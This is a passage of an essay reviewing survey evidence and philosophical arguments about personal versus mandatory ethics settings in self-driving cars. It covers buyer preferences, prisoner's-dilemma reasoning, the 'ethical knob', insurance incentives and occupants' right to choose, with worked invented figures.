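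The Japanese respondents may not have been altruists. Takaguchi and colleagues suggest that communitarian values could explain the result, but so could publicity about elderly drivers who hit pedestrians, or lower car ownership. Someone who mostly walks has a selfish reason to want cars that spare pedestrians. East Asian values in general don't explain the result well, since Liu and Liu (2021), whose survey Takaguchi and colleagues summarise, found that 580 Chinese participants preferred to buy cars that protect occupants and would pay more for them.

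In both countries, the family questions strongly shifted people's choices toward protecting the relative, whether the relative was inside or outside the car. This looks more like loyalty than selfishness. It could help pedestrians when a buyer's own children walk to school. However, owners know who usually rides in their car, and most of the people it passes are strangers, so the version with a relative inside is probably closer to what buyers think about.

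Takaguchi and colleagues also estimated the monetary value of the settings. Each participant made 36 choices between two cars with different settings and prices of £15,000, £19,000 or £23,000, or similar amounts in yen. For the average UK respondent, switching from the most-lives setting to the pedestrian setting was as unwelcome as adding £10,700 to the price, and switching to the occupants' setting was like adding £3,170. In Japan, switching from the most-lives setting to the pedestrian setting was like a price cut of £4,180, while switching to the occupants' setting was like an increase of £6,470.

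The direction of these figures is more credible than their size. The two cars in a pair never differed in price by more than £8,000, so the largest estimate is outside the range participants saw. The UK answers were also inconsistent. Roughly 44 people chose the pedestrian setting when asked directly, but according to the price model only 25 preferred it to saving the most lives.

In the same surveys, 74% of UK respondents and 82% of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car before they heard about ethics settings. When all cars had to have the same setting, the most acceptable one attracted 47% in the UK (save the occupants) and 60% in Japan (save pedestrians). Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a personal setting would persuade the most people to buy.

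That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what participants were asked. The 74% and 82% come from people who had not yet been told that the car might have to choose between lives, and nobody rated how likely they were to buy a car that came with a choice of settings. Only 23.1% in the UK and 21.1% in Japan weren't likely to buy under any of the three settings, which supports the conclusion better. Even so, participants chose only for their own car. With personal settings, they would also have to walk among cars that other people had set, which might have put some of them off.

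### When chance is an option

Only about 7% of these buyers in the UK and 3% in Japan wanted the car to decide at random. Random choice was much more popular in a 2021 Australian survey, reported in *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*. Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues showed 516 adults six crash scenarios, explained the legal position in each, and asked which outcome was the most acceptable. One option was always a random choice with equal odds, which the researchers named the Objective Decision System. It was the most common answer in five of the six scenarios, with 47% to 58% of responses.

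In the exception, about 42% of participants wanted the car to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet, who would be severely hurt, rather than kill either a motorcyclist without one or the car's passenger. Goodall's example of two motorcyclists raises the worry that such a choice punishes people for wearing helmets. Many of the Australian participants apparently accepted this penalty when it meant nobody would die.

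Among the 233 people who didn't leave the first scenario to chance, 66.5% wanted the car to go off a cliff and kill its passenger instead of hitting an innocent bystander. Opinion was about evenly split when the car had to choose between five passengers and five pedestrians crossing legally, and also when it had to choose between several passengers and one pedestrian crossing legally. The second split suggests that many respondents gave the lone pedestrian extra protection because she had done nothing wrong.

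The question asked probably explains part of the difference from the UK and Japan. People may find a lottery acceptable as a way of treating victims equally without wanting to buy a car that runs one. The word "objective" may also have made it more attractive. But the result suggests that surveys with only two options make some respondents appear to have preferences they don't have. Takaguchi and colleagues note that in a follow-up to the Moral Machine, a very large online survey of crash dilemmas, about 40% of participants chose to treat the groups equally when they had that option.

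Rafiee and colleagues also compared participants who said they owned a car with Level 2 automation, about a fifth of the sample, with everyone else. In the cliff scenario, 26.2% of the owners would sacrifice the bystander to save the passenger, compared with 12.3% of the others. The researchers conclude that owners are more likely to want protection as passengers. However, about 30% of each group would sacrifice the passenger, and fewer owners left the outcome to chance. In the scenario with the motorcyclists, owners were more likely to choose the passenger's death (14.6% against 5.6%). The comparison therefore gives only weak evidence that people who own such cars care less about those outside.

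### Passenger, pedestrian or either

Surveys about buying put everyone in the owner's position. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) tested how much the position itself matters by randomly assigning 1,390 people in Germany to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. Over four experiments, participants looked at sketches of a car that couldn't stop and had up to 15 seconds to decide, with no third option, whether it should kill the people inside or the people on the road.

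In every experiment, participants in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the car's occupants, and those in the passenger's role were the least willing. Participants got their roles at random, so the gap can't come from differences between people who drive and people who walk. Imagining themselves as passengers lowered the value participants placed on a pedestrian's life relative to their own.

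Despite this bias, most people in the passenger's role accepted one passenger's death to save several pedestrians, and most people in the pedestrian's role accepted one pedestrian's death to save several passengers. With one life on each side, most observers protected the pedestrian, which is almost the reverse of the 23% approval that Bonnefon and colleagues found. The two studies took place in different countries and used different tasks, and approving of a sacrifice may feel harder than choosing which of two people will die.

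In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) found that people's viewpoint affected their judgements only in some situations. In their first study, 184 people in virtual reality watched a car, with either a human driver or no driver, head towards two pedestrians. They saw the scene as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer and chose the more acceptable action. When the car could avoid the pedestrians by veering towards a parked van, almost everyone preferred this, including the passengers. When the only way to avoid the pedestrians was to go over a cliff, support for endangering the occupants fell to about half, and passengers were significantly less likely than pedestrians or observers to choose the cliff.

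The second study showed 368 people short animations online. When swerving would send a self-driving car into a freight train, participants largely agreed on what it should do, whichever viewpoint they had. The differences between viewpoints appeared mainly when a human was driving. Based on the two studies by Kallioinen and colleagues, the conflict between people inside and outside the car seems to depend on how much the people inside stand to lose, rather than being fixed.

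*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019), a larger set of seven studies, again found that people favour whichever position they are asked to imagine themselves in. Participants who answered quickly were more inclined to sacrifice the passenger, while those who could deliberate were more inclined to save the larger number. A setting chosen at leisure could therefore differ from the same person's first reaction.

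If taking a position biases people, one remedy is to ask them to choose without knowing which position they will have, which philosophers call reasoning behind a veil of ignorance. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this to a driverless car. According to *Moral Decision Making*, a paper critical of their method, participants learned that they would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it made the car continue. Mayer and colleagues report that participants who did this kind of exercise were afterwards more likely than a control group to favour saving the greater number in an ordinary dilemma.

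The odds explain much of the result in that exercise. Participants were told to answer from pure self-interest, and at those odds a selfish person should choose to swerve. *Moral Decision Making* objects that this makes the decision a matter of calculated risk and keeps participants from fully taking each person's perspective. The experiment is interesting because the effect carried over to a later dilemma without those instructions.

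Real owners also have some idea of whether they are more likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. Suppose a car must either swerve and kill its one passenger or stay on course and kill a group of pedestrians. If you are going to be involved, swerving is the safer policy for you only when your chance of being the passenger is below one half. Someone who walks or cycles most days would easily meet that condition, but someone who drives everywhere might not, and an honest estimate of their odds would then justify a setting that protects the passenger.

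### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Slowing for a parked van delays the occupants by a few seconds, so someone who would refuse to die for ten strangers might still agree to slow down. If the result from Kallioinen and colleagues carries over, people in the car should be willing to make a modest sacrifice to protect a pedestrian. But the pedestrians in these experiments were in plain view, whereas occupants approaching the van see nobody, and there may be nobody behind it.

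That difference could work against her. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* describes experiments that replaced certain death with varying risks of injury. Participants were more likely to favour the pedestrians as the pedestrians' risk rose, although that risk usually didn't have to be as high as the driver's. A person who thinks the pavement behind the van is probably empty might therefore feel little need to slow down. But a driving-simulator study of 40 people in Germany by Wintersberger and colleagues (2017), summarised by Takaguchi and colleagues, found that people made more altruistic choices when their own chance of survival was higher. In ordinary driving, the risks to both sides are small, so the first effect would make people less likely to favour pedestrians and the second would make them more likely to.

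The most relevant evidence is a representative survey in Germany, reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024). It used interactive graphics of everyday traffic situations to measure which manoeuvres people wanted an automated car to make. Participants cared about how the car's driving distributed risk as well as whether it avoided collisions, and they were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This is encouraging for cyclists and pedestrians, and the survey is more useful than the crash dilemmas for predicting how people would want a car to position itself in a lane. It is less clear whether the same people would accept arriving late to benefit other road users.

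Crash dilemmas may still have some bearing on everyday driving. In a later article, which Kallioinen and colleagues cite, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argued that these dilemmas represent conflicts that emerge over many journeys. For example, automation might reduce the number of people hurt but increase the share who are pedestrians. On this view, a preference for sparing pedestrians is an opinion about how to share risk, but people may not apply that opinion when they choose a profile for the drive to work.

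### From stated choices to real ones

People might also claim to be more generous than they are. Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment, in which 1,380 people imagined being a single pedestrian whom the car could save only by killing five passengers. Of those who answered directly, 41.0% wanted the car to save their own life.

The others answered in a way that kept their opinion secret. They saw the statement that the car should save them next to an unrelated one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two or with both or neither. If *p* is the share of people born in those months (15.8% in Germany) and *s* is the share who want the car to save them, then:

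share answering "both or neither" = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*)

If 57% give that answer, for example, *s* is about 40%. Researchers can therefore estimate the group's opinion without learning any individual's. The method has exposed flattering answers on other topics. In a study of hand-washing during the pandemic, it lowered the share who claimed to wash their hands properly from 94.5% to 78.1%. Mayer and colleagues got 40.1% with it, almost the same as with the direct question, so their respondents don't appear to have exaggerated their willingness to die for five strangers. That is reassuring about opinions, but they didn't use the method on people in the passenger's role or on buyers, who have more to gain from a selfish setting.

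Sincere answers can still be poor predictions of what people would do. Participants in the purchase surveys spent no money, and driverless cars of the kind they imagined were not on sale. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review from December 2025, recommends virtual environments to make such data more realistic and therefore more useful to engineers. However, choices made in a virtual environment still don't injure or delay anyone.

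People may also drive differently from how they would tell a car to drive. Luzuriaga, Heras and Kunze (2019) compared participants programming a self-driving car with participants driving in a simulator. According to Kallioinen and colleagues, those programming the car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians. If this holds for ordinary driving, a car that follows its owner's considered instructions would treat pedestrians better than one that copies the owner's habits. That would also fit Basu and colleagues' finding that people preferred to ride in a car that drove more defensively than they did.

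None of the surveys and experiments described here recorded which driving profiles owners use. Such records would be more informative than another study of hypothetical purchases, especially if they showed whether drivers switch to a calmer profile near a school. A car's software could easily log this, but the counts would need careful interpretation. A driver might choose an assertive profile because the car hesitates at junctions in the calmer ones, or might never have changed the default.

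## Does free choice leave everyone worse off?

An owner who sets her car to protect herself may gain from that choice but lose more when everyone else does the same. In their 2017 article *Autonomous Cars*, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use this possibility to argue for a single compulsory setting. Their argument works well when everyone at risk travels by car, but it needs more premises when some are on foot.

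### Gogoll and Müller's argument

The argument starts from the fact that people disagree about whom a car should protect. According to *Autonomous cars*, Pan's (2022) slide presentation summarising the article, neither governments nor manufacturers have the moral authority to decide for them. This seems to favour a personal ethics setting, since a common way to handle such disagreement is to let each person follow their own view.

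In traffic, one person's choice changes other people's risk. Anyone on the road may own a self-driving car or be endangered by one. Pan gives the example of Johanna. If she and everyone else choose a moral setting, traffic is as safe as it can be. But even if Johanna believes everyone else has chosen that setting, she is safer in a car set to put her own life first, and everyone else can reason the same way.

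In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes an argument that people who start with a moral setting will eventually switch to a selfish one when they realise that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. Nobody is then willing to make a sacrifice, so more people die. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had.

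People who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes solve a prisoner's dilemma, because they can punish those who don't cooperate. That is unlikely to work on the road, where drivers rarely meet the same stranger twice and can't see what setting another car uses. Manufacturers could agree on a common standard, but Gogoll and Müller doubt that they would agree on one worldwide, especially if customers wanted something else. They conclude that governments should introduce a mandatory ethics setting, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

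### The argument in numbers

Suppose two owners can each choose a setting that minimises total harm or one that protects the owner first. The figures below are invented and show each owner's risk of dying in a year, in chances per million.

| | The other car minimises harm | The other car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimises harm** | You 10, other owner 10 | You 16, other owner 8 |
| **Your car is selfish** | You 8, other owner 16 | You 14, other owner 14 |

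If the other car minimises harm, a selfish setting on yours cuts your risk from 10 to 8. If the other car is selfish, it cuts your risk from 16 to 14. The same is true for the other owner, but if you both choose the selfish setting, you each face a risk of 14 instead of 10. A law that made both cars minimise harm would make both of you safer.

The same figures can describe a whole city if each owner meets selfish cars in proportion to their numbers. When a share *s* of cars is selfish, the risk is 10 + 6*s* for an owner whose car minimises harm and 8 + 6*s* for an owner whose car is selfish. Selfish owners are better off than under a common rule while fewer than a third of cars are selfish. Above a third, they are worse off too, but none of them can reduce their own risk by switching back alone.

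A large robotaxi company might solve part of the problem without a law. If it ran more than a third of the cars in this city, making them all selfish would harm its own passengers, because the danger its cars posed to one another would outweigh the protection they gave their occupants.

Pan's slides include Gogoll and Müller's example of three people in two cars. The expected number of deaths in a dilemma is 1.5 with selfish settings and 1 with the mandatory setting. These figures fit a crash that must kill everyone in one car, with two people in one car and one in the other. The mandatory setting always sacrifices the person travelling alone. With selfish settings, if each car is equally likely to be sacrificed, the average is (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 deaths. Each person's chance of dying is one in two with selfish settings and one in three with the mandatory one, provided that everyone is equally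 likely to be the person travelling alone.

This example includes no pedestrians. Gogoll and Müller ask in a note whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles, but they don't answer. They also consider whether people would share cars to avoid being the smaller group. A pedestrian is often alone and can't recruit companions for protection, so a rule of saving the most lives could regularly favour a family in a car over her.

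### When the people at risk are on foot

Now suppose that selfish settings leave other cars' occupants unaffected and shift risk only onto pedestrians. Again the figures are invented, in chances per million per year:

| Person | All cars selfish | No car selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Travels by car and never walks | 8 | 10 |
| Walks and never travels by car | 18 | 10 |
| Does both | 26 | 20 |

People who never walk prefer a world in which every car is selfish. They face no prisoner's dilemma among themselves, because their selfish choices don't harm one another. A mandatory rule would leave each of them worse off by 2, so they would have no self-interested reason to vote for it. Gogoll and Müller describe their reasoning as contractarian, meaning that it justifies a rule by showing that the people subject to it would have reason to agree to it. That justification fails for occupants who never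 walk, even though the rule reduces total deaths.

People who both ride in self-driving cars and walk still face the dilemma. Suppose an owner's setting affects her risk in the car, while other owners' settings determine her risk on foot. If everyone else's car is set to minimise harm, switching hers to the selfish setting lowers her total risk from 20 to 18. If everyone else uses the selfish setting, switching lowers it from 28 to 26. She therefore has a reason to switch in either case. But her risk is 26 if everyone switches and 20 if no one does, so she also has a reason to support a law that stops everyone from switching.

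A car owner doesn't have to walk much to be better off under the common rule. If she walks *k* times as much as the pedestrian in the table, her risk is 8 + 18*k* when all cars are selfish and 10 + 10*k* when none is, so the common rule is better for her when *k* is above one quarter. Many car owners may walk that much, particularly in cities. Someone who drives from a garage at home to a garage at work may not, though their children might.

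For everyone else, the case for a common rule has to rest on fairness. A person who never travels by car gets none of the protection and bears an extra risk of 8 so that an occupant can avoid a risk of 2. She hasn't agreed to this and has no setting of her own to change in response. Someone can consider this unfair without claiming that the rule would make the occupant better off.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives some support for the pattern in these figures, though not for their size. It compared planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, including a selfish planner that reduced only the automated car's own risk and an ethical one that also accounted for risk to other people. Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one lowered the risk to vulnerable road users by more than it raised the risk to the car, though vulnerable road users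 still carried more risk than the car did. The comparison used the 100 highest risks that each planner produced, so it reflects the worst moments more than ordinary driving. Simulated pedestrians may also behave differently from real ones.

A rule that minimises total deaths doesn't necessarily protect pedestrians. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from a 2019 article by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths. The remaining deaths from one company's cars are split equally between passengers and pedestrians. The other company's cars kill nine pedestrians for every passenger, and customers flock to them. If 200 deaths remained in each case, the first company's cars would kill 100 pedestrians and the second's would kill 180. The total would be the same, so the rule would give no reason to prefer the first company. To rule out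 the second, a regulator would also need to limit the share of harm that falls on people outside the car.

### Heavier cars

Buyers can already make themselves safer and other people less safe by choosing a heavier car. If two cars collide head-on and stay together, each one's speed changes by the closing speed multiplied by the other car's share of their combined mass. At a closing speed of 90 km/h, two 1,200 kg cars each change speed by 45 km/h. If one of them weighs 2,400 kg instead, its speed changes by only 30 km/h and the lighter car's by 60 km/h. A larger change of speed generally means worse injuries.

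If both owners buy the 2,400 kg car, the figure is again 45 km/h for each. They have paid for extra metal and fuel but are no safer in this crash than when both cars were light. Weight is therefore a purer arms race than the ethics settings in the first example, where everyone's risk rose when everyone chose selfishly.

Weight matters less when the car hits a pedestrian. By the same formula, a 75 kg person takes on about 94% of the lighter car's speed and 97% of the heavier one's. The height and shape of the car's front probably matter more, as does whether the driver or the sensors can see the pedestrian over or around it. The calculation ignores crumple zones and everything drivers do to avoid a crash, so it shows who gains and loses from weight but doesn't give a death rate.

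A defender of personal settings could argue that the law already lets people buy heavy cars, which protect their occupants while putting others at greater risk. That shows some inconsistency in singling out software, but it doesn't show that the law is right to allow heavy cars. Selfish settings are also more likely to spread, because extra weight costs money and is visible to other people, while a setting could be free, invisible and selected in a second. On the other hand, a manufacturer could withdraw a setting with an update, while a heavy car stays on the road for years.

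### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, examined how the law would treat a hypothetical car that lets its passenger choose between three modes. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, in egoistic mode it always does the reverse, and in impartial mode all lives count equally, so the car minimises the number of deaths.

The three also considered a continuous version of the knob. The passenger's life has a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a third party's life has the weight 1 − *x*. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and takes the action with the lower result. If *x* is 0.6, the passenger counts one and a half times as much as a third party. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 ×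 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, while a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

The number of people also matters. With the first set of probabilities and the same knob position, but four passengers and two pedestrians, the scores are 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for going straight, so the car now goes straight.

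At the extreme, the pedestrian's protection almost disappears. Contissa and colleagues describe a passenger who values his own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's. His car would go straight and certainly kill a pedestrian rather than swerve and expose the passenger to a 2% risk of death. It would swerve only if his own risk of death from swerving were below about 1%. The researchers doubt that the law would excuse such a choice, and leave it to legislation or the courts to decide how much selfishness is acceptable.

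The legal analysis by Contissa and colleagues suggests that giving passengers the choice could legally excuse an outcome that a manufacturer could not lawfully build in by itself, which should worry pedestrians. In many legal systems, a person who harms someone because it was the only way to escape a serious danger can plead necessity, which may remove criminal liability. A human driver who stays on course and kills several pedestrians to save himself might have this defence, provided he didn't create the danger. A programmer who decides in advance that the car will do the same is in no danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no jurisdiction could justify that program. But if the passenger selects egoistic mode, his own life is at stake in the crash, so the defence may be available again.

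The defence wouldn't cover a case in which the passenger is safe and the car must choose between hitting several pedestrians and hitting one bystander. There the knob has no effect, and Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths. Even where the passenger escapes punishment, he might still have to pay damages. If the knob offers a setting that the law forbids, both the manufacturer and the passenger would be liable.

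Taking the choice away from occupants wouldn't necessarily help people outside the car. Contissa and colleagues expect that if manufacturers chose the setting instead, competition for buyers would push them towards protecting passengers. Customers could then still get a selfish setting by buying a brand that uses one.

### Letting the setting evolve

Later work replaced the knob's fixed position with one the car learns. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) simulated cars that learn from collisions how to trade off their passengers' ethical preferences against social values. Each car has a neural network that sets the knob. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, keeps the networks that score well, varies and combines them, and repeats this over many generations.

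According to *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a set of student lecture notes on the simulation, the knob's position here represents the car's assessment of how much the lives inside and outside it matter in the situation. This assessment takes into account the number of pedestrians, how badly they or the passengers might be hurt, and the moral attitude the passenger selected. The cars behave randomly at first. A car is rewarded if it turns away when the average car would have gone straight, because it has reduced expected losses more than the average car would have. It is punished if it goes straight when the average car would have turned.

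In the game that Gogoll and Müller describe, selection favours selfishness because a selfish owner always does a little better than a considerate one. The simulation changes this, because a car can lose points for being more selfish than its peers. The reward and the punishment resemble compensation and liability, which could have a similar effect on real owners. In the two-owner example, where selfishness is worth 2, a penalty for it would have to exceed 2 to make the considerate setting the better choice.

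The behavior that evolves therefore depends heavily on the size of the rewards, which the designers choose. Comparing each car with the average also has a weakness. If most cars go straight in a situation where they should turn, they aren't punished for it. A community of inconsiderate cars would start from a low standard, and would improve only if a few cars turned and received enough reward to outweigh the danger to their own passengers.

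### Could insurance prices correct the harm?

Contissa and colleagues expect selfish settings to raise the price of third-party insurance or reduce its coverage. Otherwise, owners would take more risk because somebody else pays for the consequences, a problem known as moral hazard. They infer this effect on insurance from the added danger to third parties and offer no price data, but the invented pedestrian figures illustrate the conditions under which a surcharge would work.

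If each car has one occupant and there are as many pedestrians as cars, a selfish setting adds 8 pedestrian deaths a year per million cars. If insurers had to pay $9.4 million per death, which Goodall cites as the official US value, the fair surcharge for the setting would be about $75 a year. The setting lowers the owner's risk by 2 in a million, which is worth about $19 at the same value. An owner who valued her life at the official figure would therefore decline the selfish setting, even without a law against it.

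The incentive to give up the selfish setting is weaker than it looks. If insurers paid for only one death in four, because courts blamed the pedestrian or nobody could prove that the setting made a difference, the surcharge would drop to $19 and the incentive would disappear. The same would happen if insurers paid for every death but the average payment was $2.35 million. An owner who valued her own life at more than four times the official figure would keep the selfish setting even at the full surcharge, so the richest owners might well be the last to give it up.

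Insurers would also need to know which setting was active. If they spread the cost over all their customers, a single owner would pay almost nothing extra for switching to the selfish setting. They couldn't rely on her claims record either, because eight extra deaths per million cars a year is one for every 125,000 years of driving by a single car. They would have to set the price using data pooled across many cars with the same setting, which manufacturers are the most likely to hold. Driving profiles are even harder to price, because a driver might switch between them several times in one trip.

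Insurance also covers only harm that leads to a claim. A pedestrian who steps back from the kerb or gives up on crossing is worse off but won't file one. Payment after a death goes to the family, which doesn't make the risk acceptable to the person who bore it. Insurance prices could probably make selfish settings less common, especially if the law made owners or manufacturers pay for harm regardless of fault. They would work better alongside a legal limit on how selfish a setting can be than in place of one.

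### Objections to the model

People may be less selfish than the model assumes. In the two-owner example, switching to a selfish setting lowers your risk by 2 and raises the other owner's by 6. If you care about a stranger's risk more than one third as much as your own, you will choose the considerate setting whatever the other owner does. Surveys on whether people choose selfishly give mixed results. Krügel and Uhl found that German participants accepted some risk for others, and they suggest that the social dilemma may lessen when the choice involves risk instead of certain death. This weakens the prediction that everyone ends up selfish, but the problem remains, because even a selfish minority endangers others, and some people, whom a common rule would reassure, are considerate only as long as they think most others are.

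Everyday driving also has different payoffs. Driving faster past the parked van saves the occupants time without making them safer, and they endanger pedestrians who don't endanger them, as in the second example. Between cars, trying to save time can produce a prisoner's dilemma. One assertive car gains at a busy junction when the others give way, but if every car pushes in, they block each other and everyone may arrive later. Gogoll and Müller's reasoning therefore applies better to assertive merging than to driving faster past a hidden kerb.

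Even if one rule for everyone is best, it need not be the rule that minimises deaths. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes seven adults at the side of a road. One runs across, correctly judging that she can clear an approaching car's lane. Five follow too late and are in its path. The seventh stays on the pavement. A car that minimises deaths would swerve and hit either the first runner or the person who waited, with no basis for choosing between them. Lawlor argues that it should brake and stay in its lane, because pavements, crossings and traffic islands should remain safe places even when entering them would save more lives. Otherwise, people who run into the road could get a careful bystander killed.

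Lawlor's rule could also be compulsory. Unlike counting lives, it would give pedestrians a place where they can rely on being left alone, but it would sometimes lead to more deaths, as it does here. Another option is to protect whoever faces the greatest risk. Contissa and colleagues test this with a car that can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Protecting the person at greatest risk means swerving, although that raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. They find this hard to accept, because someone who didn't know which of the four people they were would face a 45% chance of death if the car swerved and 22.5% if it went straight.

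Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the owner's survival, and that a compulsory rule does the same for the state by sacrificing some people to save others. He adds that a public scheme for choosing victims could cause widespread fear, much as people would avoid hospitals that killed healthy visitors for their organs. He would build cars with no rules for choosing one life over another. He accepts that this would save fewer lives than an impartial mandatory setting, though more than selfish personal ones.

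This position is coherent for crash dilemmas but much harder to apply to ordinary driving, where Krügel and Uhl argue that automated cars distribute risk between road users whether or not anyone programs them to. Leaving the choice out of the menu would stop occupants from making it more selfishly, but engineers would still have to pick a speed for approaching the van.

The most practical objection is that a compulsory rule could keep people from buying the cars. Contissa and colleagues raise this concern, and in surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people were much less willing to buy the cars under regulation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk is 40 in a million for someone in a human-driven car, 14 in an automated car with selfish settings, and 10 when a rule makes all automated cars minimise harm. If 60% of people would buy automated cars with a free choice of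 settings, the average risk is 24.4 in a million. Ignoring any effects between the two kinds of car, the rule lowers that average only if more than 52% still buy. The rule would therefore be worthwhile despite a modest drop in sales, but not if sales collapsed as the surveys suggest. It is uncertain whether they would, since a rule about approach speeds or room for cyclists would burden buyers much less than the one in those surveys.

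## Should occupants have the right to choose?

If occupants have a right to decide how their own car treats their lives, a common rule could wrong them, and the deaths it prevents wouldn't fully justify it. Philosophers who defend such a right mostly discuss crashes in which someone is certain to die, but the idea also applies to ordinary driving. *Why Self-Driving Cars Need ‘Morality’ Settings* (Vanian, 2019) reports that Omoju Miller, a machine learning engineer at the software company GitHub, recommended a setting that would let owners decide whether their cars speed and pass others or keep to the limit.

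### The designer as an unauthorised proxy

*Technology as Moral Proxy* (Millar, 2015) starts with a patient called Jane, who has an implanted defibrillator that she can't switch off herself when she faces decisions about the end of her life. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy because it carries out a moral decision on behalf of whoever set it. A human proxy should follow the patient's wishes, so he thinks the device should have a switch that Jane can use.

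He then imagines a man called Steve in a self-driving car heading for the tunnel where a child has tripped in the road. If Google's engineers have programmed the car to protect Steve whenever it isn't legally at fault, the car acts as Google's proxy. Steve might feel obliged to risk his life for a child, but the car would override him. Millar considers this paternalistic even if Google's choice happens to match Steve's, because Steve had no part in it. He thinks Steve should decide, since Steve is the one whose life is directly at risk.

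In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar had already compared the tunnel problem to decisions about chemotherapy and resuscitation, which doctors generally leave to the patient. If drivers had the same freedom, a very old driver might always choose to save the child, and an animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer.

The comparison is convincing when Steve chooses the wall, because he is accepting his own death, as a patient may. It fails when he chooses to hit the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy doesn't endanger anyone else, but Steve would be making an end-of-life decision for somebody else. Millar's own criterion, that the person whose life is directly at risk should decide, applies to the child as much as to Steve. At most, that criterion supports a right to take more risk on oneself, and even that right would need a limit if Steve had his daughter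 in the back seat.

Taking away Steve's option of hitting the child also isn't paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, whereas this restriction protects the child. It therefore fits John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's liberty against his will only to prevent harm to others (discussed in Hölzer, 2025, *Enter Technico*).

Consent could justify the risk to someone outside the car, but it is hard to establish. Bracanović gives the example of ordering a pizza. The customer uses the delivery driver to get dinner, the driver uses the customer to earn wages, and each can presume that the other agrees. But the customer can't presume that the driver also agrees to be run over to keep the customer's car from hitting the back of a truck.

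Millar's argument gives little support to someone who wants a hurried driving profile. In the Robohub article, Millar accepts that engineers can't ask users about everything and proposes that, like doctors, they ask only when a choice is morally serious enough. How fast a car approaches a parked van would probably fall below that threshold. The proposal would leave occupants the most serious decisions, which are also the ones where people outside the car have the most to lose.

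Millar's point about informed consent is more useful for everyday driving. He finds default settings problematic when users don't know what the settings do, and prefers that users activate certain modes explicitly. A driver who sees only the word "hurried" in a menu can't tell what the car will do at crossings. Better labels would help her make an informed choice, but the pedestrian still wouldn't have consented to it.

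### When people disagree about what is right

Another argument for choice is that the tunnel case has no correct answer. Some thoughtful people would save the child and others wouldn't, so a designer who picks one outcome for every customer imposes a view that many of them reject. Bracanović opposes personal settings, but he also worries that mandatory ones take moral judgement away from individuals in the situations where they may most need to exercise it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had a similar worry. Bracanović doesn't think a referendum would solve the problem, because a majority vote on capital punishment or abortion doesn't determine whether either is right.

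But pedestrians also have views on how fast a car should pass a van, and letting each occupant follow his conscience settles the matter without them. Bracanović is right that voting doesn't establish moral truth, but legislators can set a common limit without claiming to have established it. A low speed limit outside a school doesn't settle how much a child's life is worth, but drivers who think it too low still have to obey it.

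A common rule can also be compatible with autonomy. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat social deliberation as part of human autonomy, alongside self-determination and the good life. On that view, people also exercise autonomy when they help decide how cars will drive on their streets. Of the three parts, social deliberation is the only one a pedestrian can exercise over somebody else's car.

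Disagreement among occupants is still some reason to let them choose. If one occupant wants to give up her life for a stranger and another doesn't, a law that forces both to do the same needs a strong justification. The case for letting them choose is much weaker when they disagree about how much danger someone else should face.

### Keeping someone responsible

Letting occupants choose might also help ensure that somebody answers for a crash. Soltanzadeh and colleagues define a responsibility gap as a case where someone could have controlled a morally significant event, but nobody can fairly bear responsibility for it. They give the example of a society that doesn't require lightning rods on buildings, because storms are rare there and rods are expensive. Lightning strikes a building and kills several people. A rod would have saved them, but the builder followed the rules, the officials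 relied on the evidence they had, and no rod malfunctioned.

If the law let manufacturers ignore the moral consequences of their designs, self-driving cars could leave no one responsible for the harm they cause, because programmers would have breached no duty and users would have had no control. If users can customize the car's settings, the manufacturer is responsible for providing that option and users are responsible for what they choose. Soltanzadeh and colleagues compare this to the invention of the bicycle helmet, which made head injuries easier to prevent and so gave both manufacturers and riders new duties.

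The lightning example supports a mandatory setting at least as well as it supports a right to choose. If the law had required rods, a builder who left one out would have been responsible, and nobody would have needed to offer residents a choice. A law on approach speeds would make the manufacturer responsible for following it and legislators responsible for its contents.

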